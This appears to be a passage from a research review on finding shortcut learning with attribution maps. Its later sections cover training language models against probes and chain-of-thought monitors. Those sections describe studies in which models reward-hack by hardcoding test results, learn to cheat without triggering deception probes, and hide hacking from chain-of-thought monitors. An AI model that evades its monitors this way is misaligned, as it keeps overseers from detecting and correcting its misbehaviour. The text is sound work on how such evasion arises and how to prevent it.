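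Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare three networks in a method they call OSCAR. One is the audited network, another is trained on balanced data, and the last predicts the suspected attribute, for example the patient's sex. Each network's maps yield a ranking of image regions. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings from the audited, attribute and balanced networks, the method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ predicts and correlates what remains:

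$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high value means that the audited network relies on regions that reveal the patient's sex more than the diagnosis requires. On photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the score rose with the strength of the link between attribute and label in the training data. Because it compares rankings over a whole dataset, it can detect cues that radiologists cannot see, which is an advance on inspecting heatmaps one by one. It requires labels for the attribute and enough balanced data to train a network.

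A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), computes the score for each image and groups similar patterns, since a shortcut may affect only some patients. On five datasets, the groups helped to identify subsets with many errors. This method also needs a named attribute.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that its concept scores correlated with networks' reliance on a planted shortcut, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. These correlations are across a series of networks trained with different amounts of the shortcut. An auditor has only one network, and so a single score with no series to compare it to.

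Methods that look for shortcuts nobody has identified in advance usually summarise many maps for a person to read. The best-known is SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender found too unreliable in four of their nine tests. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* uses SpRAy on brain scans. It computes a relevance map for each scan, shrinks the maps, groups similar ones and averages each group, so that a person inspects a few averages instead of thousands of heatmaps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up saliency over meaningful segments of the image and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small share of images. Such shortcuts are easy to miss when reading individual maps, because a person who looks at fifty heatmaps has a 61% chance of seeing none from a group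 that makes up 1% of the data.

Work on audio classifiers comes closest to meeting an auditor's needs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that finds the moments of a recording that drove each prediction and groups the recurring sounds for people to audit. The method reliably uncovered planted links, such as a classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause. However, the experimenters chose the links, and laughter is easy to name.

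*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes the person from the process. Its method flags concepts that a vision model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment, with examples for hummingbirds and freight cars. It still needs images from such an environment for comparison. For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites earlier findings that how well each attribution method works depends on the type of shortcut and the parameter settings, so an auditor would have to pick the right method before knowing what she was looking for.

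An attribution map cannot show a shortcut that is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM on one of those misclassified pictures could not reveal the patch, but tracing the prediction back to the training images did. An explainer that is itself a trained network can also miss a shortcut that the classifier learned after the explainer was trained. *Learn to Rank* (2026) fine-tuned a classifier on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added. The explainer, trained on the unmodified classifier, at first marked the usual features, and it marked the circle only after the researchers refined its map against the new classifier for a few steps.

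### Checks that need no map

The experiments above all relied on behavioural tests to establish whether a network used a shortcut, and auditors can run these tests too. In Clark and colleagues' study, the network trained with the watermark as a shortcut had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same bias and 0.79 on images where the watermark was balanced. The network trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both. The shortcut network therefore dropped 13 points and the balanced one none, although their maps barely differed. In a second experiment, where the shortcut was the brightness of the whole picture, the shortcut network's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, while the balanced network's stayed at 0.89.

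If the auditor suspects the hospital token, she can paste it onto X-rays and count how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The test takes little effort. If none of 100 healthy X-rays changes to pneumonia, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. She should also record changes in the score, because a token can shift a probability without crossing the threshold. The result applies only to that token. A changed prediction also doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut, because an unfamiliar object can disturb a network that never did. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the network trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the images where watermarks appeared mostly with dogs.

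Measuring accuracy separately for each group can test for shortcuts that can't be pasted into an image, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. This requires a label for the shortcut and enough patients whose diagnosis differs from the one the shortcut predicts. With 25 such patients and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 percentage points, so only a large drop in accuracy would be detectable.

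Testing on images from another hospital can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of, without labels for it. The images have to differ from the training data in the feature the shortcut uses, and a random held-out split does not differ in this way. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated pictures that relied on shortcuts even though its test set was properly separated from its training set. All the real photographs had passed through one online service and all the synthetic ones through one generator, so traces of file processing distinguished the two classes in both sets. Removing one trace led the detector to rely on another.

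A drop in accuracy at a new hospital also does not show what caused it, as the edema results at Stanford demonstrated. Achara and colleagues add that such tests can reveal that a model does badly on a subgroup without locating the part of the image responsible.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody named

These tests require the auditor to know what to test, and a map can suggest candidates. She doesn't have to trust the map. If it highlights a token, she can paste the token onto other X-rays to find out whether it matters, and a false alarm takes an afternoon to rule out. The poor results for tags and watermarks are less damaging for this use, because those maps did mark the tag. They didn't show whether the network used it, which a flip test can check.

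Missed shortcuts are more serious than false alarms, because nothing prompts anyone to test for them. Attribution maps can fail to show shortcuts that are spread over the whole image or absent from the inspected images, so a clean map is weak evidence that a model uses no shortcuts, even if the map was never trained on.

The evidence that maps reveal unsuspected shortcuts consists largely of cases such as the horse watermark, the hairstyles of nurses, and the dark corners that Grad-CAM exposed in skin photographs. These discoveries are real, but nobody counts the audits in which a map led to no discovery, and the cases don't show that the maps were needed to find the shortcuts. In Clark and colleagues' pictures, an edge filter also marked the watermark. Someone who looked through the horse photographs with a list of their most prominent details might have found it too, much as Zech and colleagues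 noticed the inverted colours by looking through the X-rays.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* treats a map as a claim about causes only if it beats the best trivial control. No attribution method met that standard on one detector, which judged 96 of 100 edited frames to be real, but most did on another. An auditor could test her search for shortcuts the same way, by giving one group of reviewers the network's heatmaps and another the output of an edge filter, then counting the shortcuts each group finds. The closest thing to such a trial is the comparison among unwarned participants in the 2022 user study, where those with heatmaps rated the spurious network one point lower than those who saw only its predictions.

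## Training against interpretability signals in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice about their inspection tools. A model that learns to write computer programs by trial and error may learn to pass the tests by copying in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Like the hospital token, this shortcut helps in training but is useless elsewhere. A developer with a reward hacking detector can build its score into the training signal, or keep the detector out of training and use it only to test the finished model.

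Some detectors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Others read its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether the model is, for example, lying or producing toxic language.

### What a probe measures

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained probes to detect toxic replies. They had a language model reply to toxic internet comments, averaged the activations of one layer over each reply to get a vector $h$, and used a separate toxicity classifier to label the replies. Then they fitted a logistic regression to 500 labelled replies:

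$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Ten probes fitted to different sets of 500 replies had weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so quite different directions in the activations can separate toxic replies from harmless ones.

A probe can recover a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property, and some of the probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn these labels. If a probe scored 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, much of its accuracy could come from memorising. Input gradients don't have this problem, because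 computing them doesn't involve training a probe.

### The case for keeping the detector out of training

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the objection its best-known name when he wrote that "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." He argues that developers may train on a model's output, but never on how the model reached it or on the tool that reveals this, because they need that tool to notice when the model misbehaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had made the point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them about ordinary language models.

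The Goodhart effect also applies here, because a model can lower the detector's score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses, and training rewards either change. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites as evidence an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. The model kept hacking, but its chain of thought no longer made this obvious.

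John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further than Mowshowitz and objects even to training against bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His objection would apply to most current language models, since the usual training methods reward answers that look good to a human or AI judge. Mowshowitz's rule permits such training but needs a clear line between a model's outputs and its inner workings. The chain of thought counts as both, because the model writes it like any other text and people read it as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

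Critics who want to keep a detector out of training treat the evidence as a series of fallbacks. If a developer has trained on a model's answers, she can still check its chain of thought, and if she has trained on that too, she can check the activations. Once she has also trained on the activations and the misbehaviour is no longer visible, she has nothing left to check. The critics also fear that AI companies will adopt any useful technique unless somebody first shows that it hides misbehaviour, and they think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

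Parts of the industry have accepted the argument as it applies to the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish evaluations of how easy their models are to monitor and, all else being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The brief treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, because monitoring misses harms that need no complex reasoning and very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

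A developer can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in Anthropic's training of its Claude models. One technical error exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. The case in Opus 4 seems to have resulted from unclear priorities. An auditor therefore needs a record of what the training signal contained, as well as the developer's word that the detector was kept out of it.

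*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping a copy of the model from before the detector entered training. Evaluators would test the earlier copy and trust the later one no more than the earlier one, and the company would publish both. The post also argues that repeated rounds of training against the detector are worse than a single round. Suppose each round of ordinary training creates ten bad habits, and training against the detector then removes the nine it catches. After ten rounds, the model has ten bad habits that the detector can't find.

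An earlier copy would help less with the X-ray classifier, because the hospital already knows that the old network relies on the token and wants to know whether the repair worked.

### The case for research on training with internals

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study how to use model internals in training. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he says that some goals, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons, may be easier to specify through internals than through behaviour. Ross and colleagues had a similar motive for penalising input gradients. Nanda adds that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow behaviour as a proxy but forbid internals. He thinks that whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody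 has established yet.

He also doubts that interpretability has been shown to work as a test set. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers interpretability's role in Anthropic's safety reports experimental, with no decision depending on it. The argument for keeping a detector out of training depends on the detector working, just as the argument for leaving attribution maps alone depends on untouched maps being informative. However, an unreliable detector may still be worth protecting if researchers can improve it later.

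Nanda worries less about training against a frozen probe than about training against one that the developer keeps refitting. After training against a frozen probe, the developer can probably fit a new probe to the finished model and find the property again. Refitting the probe every 100 steps and training against each new version pushes the model away from any representation that a probe could read. Nanda offers this as an intuition that researchers still need to test.

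He also expects the outcome to depend on the model's alternatives. The detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can also do well honestly, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the honest solution is to learn. By the same reasoning, the X-ray network is less likely to keep using a penalised token if signs of disease in the lungs are easy to learn.

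Another argument is that developers have long used something similar. A reward model, which scores answers during training, is often a language model with a linear layer on top, so it amounts to a probe on the last layer's activations. The comparison is imperfect because those activations usually come from a separate network, not from the model being trained.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using model internals in training. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each training example and keep only the intended lessons, an approach it calls intentional design. The unintended lessons it lists include spurious correlations, so intentional design would be another way to remove shortcuts.

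In the essay's example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into directions with labels such as "pirate-style language", and Goodfire measures how strongly the gradient points along each one. A developer could then let the model learn the mathematics but not the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn pirate speech. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that do not work against what the model would learn from the data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes the gradients).

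Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the tests remain an independent check. The training tools have to use little compute, while the tests can be slow and thorough because they run only once, before release. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be.

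In the discussion thread *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one critic replied that choosing among the parts of an update helps only if people can identify and correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question, since in July 2026 it announced a private test of its training platform for language models.

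Byrnes defends a narrower idea based on the human brain. People feel good or bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the brain's own beliefs. He thinks these beliefs stay accurate because rewards change desires but do not directly change the beliefs that the reward system responds to. A language model has no such separation. In a later footnote, Byrnes qualifies the argument by saying that although the reward cannot create a deceptive plan that escapes detection, it will reinforce one that arises by chance.

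### Direct and indirect pressure

Byrnes's footnote describes indirect pressure, which makes undetected behaviour more common once it has occurred. Under direct pressure, training changes what the detector measures.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $R(y)$, for example its test result minus $\lambda$ times a probe's score. The usual method, called policy gradient, updates the model in the direction

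$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(y)-B)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$, and $B$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Answers with rewards above $B$ become more likely, and the others become less likely. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so the formula contains no derivative of the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe penalty in this kind of training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to write the same answer with different activations. The activations can still change as a side effect.

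A developer can instead add the probe's score to an ordinary loss and differentiate it. The score $p$ depends on the activations $h_\theta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\lambda\,p(h_\theta) = \lambda\,p(1-p)\;w\cdot\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

Training now pushes the activations away from the direction $w$, whatever the model writes. An attribution loss works the same way. For the input-gradient penalty on one image, with $F_\theta$ as the summed log-probabilities and $A_d = 1$ on the masked pixels,

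$$\nabla_\theta\,\lambda\sum_d\Big(A_d\frac{\partial F_\theta}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2 = 2\lambda\sum_d A_d^2\;\frac{\partial F_\theta}{\partial x_d}\;\frac{\partial^2 F_\theta}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_d}$$

The last factor in the gradient of an attribution loss is the derivative of the map with respect to the parameters, so each training step directly flattens the map over the token. Good results from reinforcement learning with a probe are therefore weak support for attribution losses. Among the ways optimization can affect a map, rewarding a model with a detector's score is most like choosing the network with the cleanest map, except that training repeats this choice for every batch of answers.

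Indirect pressure can still produce dishonest models, as this example with invented figures illustrates. An honest answer passes the tests 60% of the time, while two reward hacks always pass. The detector catches only one of the hacks. The fourth column gives the reward minus the detector's score, so $\lambda = 1$.

| Answer | Test reward | Detector score | Reward after detector penalty | Probability under the original model | Reward after both penalties |
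|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Detected hack | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Undetected hack | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

With the detector penalty alone, the undetected hack earns the most. The last column also subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's, a penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point. If the new model always gives an answer that the original gave with probability $q$, the divergence is $-\ln q$, which is 9.2 for the undetected hack and 0.7 for the honest answer. The honest answer now earns the most, because the original model would hardly ever have written the undetected hack. If the original model had written it often, this penalty would not have helped.

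### When honest behaviour resulted

Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output, but Taufeeque and colleagues built a programming environment in which reward hacking arises by itself because models can hardcode the expected test results. They trained four models in this environment against deception probes. Some training runs produced honest models, and others produced models that cheated without triggering the probe. When both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough, the models became honest and passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

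By the end of training, the models that cheated undetected often had lower probe scores than the honest ones, so an auditor who picked the model with the lowest score could have chosen a dishonest one. Taufeeque and colleagues also refitted the probe periodically during training, which hardly changed how often training produced honest models. That is mildly reassuring about Nanda's worry, but he was asking whether probes would still work on the finished model.

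Deception probes can also become less accurate when developers never train against them. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, without a probe penalty, in a version of the environment where the model could see the test case and a penalty on long answers made cheating the best strategy. The AUC of general deception probes, fitted to examples from other tasks, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. An AUC of 0.38 means that the probe usually gives the honest answer the higher deception score. A new probe, fitted after training to examples of this kind of cheating, had an AUC of 1.00. The activations still separated cheating from honest work, but not along the direction that had indicated deception in general.

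The models also called this kind of cheating acceptable more often after training, in 45–65% of replies compared with 10–40% before. The general probes may therefore have failed because the models had come to represent cheating as legitimate. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift in the activations.

General probes fitted after training also did badly, so refitting alone was not enough. The probe that worked was fitted on labelled examples of the behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to look for has no such examples, just as she cannot run a flip test for a hospital tag she doesn't suspect.

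Results may differ between experiments because only some let the model score well honestly. Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded a model for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect, so it could not score well by being honest. Simple linear probes did badly, while two other, more robust designs held up. About 30% of the drop in detection remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so part of the drop must have come from changed activations, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

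Goodfire's experiment in *Features as Rewards* (2026) is close to the opposite case. The aim was to stop a model from making up facts, and a model can easily learn to say that it doesn't know. Some probes flagged doubtful claims so that the model could withdraw or correct them, and others graded the corrections to provide the reward. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not raise its reward. The trained model was 58% less likely than the original to make up facts, a figure that includes the help it got from the probes while answering. The probes still detected invented facts when applied to the trained model itself.

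### Probes for toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz tried both direct and indirect pressure on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model without alignment training. The model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of their toxic test comments.

The indirect method is preference training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model then learned to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, a toxicity classifier that reads only the text picked the replies instead. No gradient passes through the probe or the classifier. The direct method trains the model to reproduce toxic comments, as a developer might do with unfiltered social media text, and adds the probe's score to the loss. Here the gradient passes through the probe, whose weights stay fixed.

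The last three columns of the table give the trained model's AUC for probes used in the penalty or selection, probes held out from training, and new probes fitted after training. For fine-tuning without a penalty, the first of these columns gives the AUC of the same probes when the model isn't trained against them.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
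|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, preference training with probes left the probes more accurate than preference training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had an incentive to preserve the features that separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones. But in both cases the model saw only pairs of texts, so it isn't clear why only the probe's choices should create that incentive. They used a single random seed and describe their results as noisy, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

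Another reason to doubt the text classifier's lead in reducing toxicity is that the same classifier chose the preferred replies and later counted the toxic ones. Training had therefore optimized the measure used in the comparison.

Training directly against a single probe lowered its AUC from 0.974 to 0.942, but refitting the probe restored it. Toxicity fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies in 100, which is well within the margin of error. In a separate test with ten probes, toxicity was 40% without a penalty. Penalising the average of the probes' scores left it between 36% and 42% as the penalty weight rose from 1 to 1000, while using the probes in turn lowered it to 32% at best. The training text was toxic, so the ordinary loss kept teaching what the penalty discouraged.

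A probe's threshold can also stop working while its AUC stays stable. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered all the probe scores without changing their order much. Suppose toxic replies scored 0.8 and harmless ones 0.3 before training, and 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. The AUC is perfect both times, but an auditor who still flags everything above 0.5 now misses every toxic reply. She has to reset the threshold using labelled replies from the trained model.

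Probes have some advantages over chain-of-thought monitors as training signals. A developer can hold back probes fitted to other data or layers, and can fit new ones after training. Chain-of-thought monitors all read the same text, so if training removes the relevant reasoning from it, none of them will find that reasoning. A developer who trains on the chain of thought also gives up more, because people can read it directly but can't read raw activations. However, a probe penalty also changes the text, and researchers don't yet know how often different detectors fail together.

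### What carries over to attribution maps

An auditor of an image classifier should also keep some measures out of training, and these should differ in kind from the ones the developer optimized. Attribution maps resemble the chain of thought in that people read them directly, and many attribution methods use the same derivatives. After training with an input-gradient penalty, occlusion is therefore a better check than integrated gradients, which also uses input gradients.

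The auditor should also recalibrate her checks on the finished network, even if the developer changed only the training data, because what counted as a normal attribution map for the old network may not be normal for the repaired one. General deception probes failed after training that never involved them, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that attribution maps became less faithful after foreground-only images were added to the training set.

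Researchers can refit an outdated probe on new labelled examples to get a new direction $w$, but they cannot refit an input gradient. The network's parameters, the image and the output fully determine $\partial F/\partial x$. If a penalty has flattened this gradient at every image while the prediction still depends on the token, no new data will make the gradient at those images reveal the token.

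The auditor could instead fit a probe to the image network's activations to see whether they reveal the token, but a probe could easily find the token in a network whose predictions ignore it. Last-layer retraining works because a network's features contain information that its last layer hardly uses, and the same may be true of the token in a repaired network.

Goodfire's frozen copy would not work with an attribution loss either. A language model writes the text that the frozen copy reads, so training can improve the score by changing the text. But an image classifier does not produce the X-rays, so the frozen copy's map of an X-ray stays the same throughout training. A penalty on that map has zero gradient with respect to the trained network's parameters and so has no effect. A developer could use the frozen copy's maps to change the data, for example by giving more weight to X-rays on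 which the copy ignored the token. This would apply only indirect pressure, as Delzer and Bender's clustering of attribution maps did.
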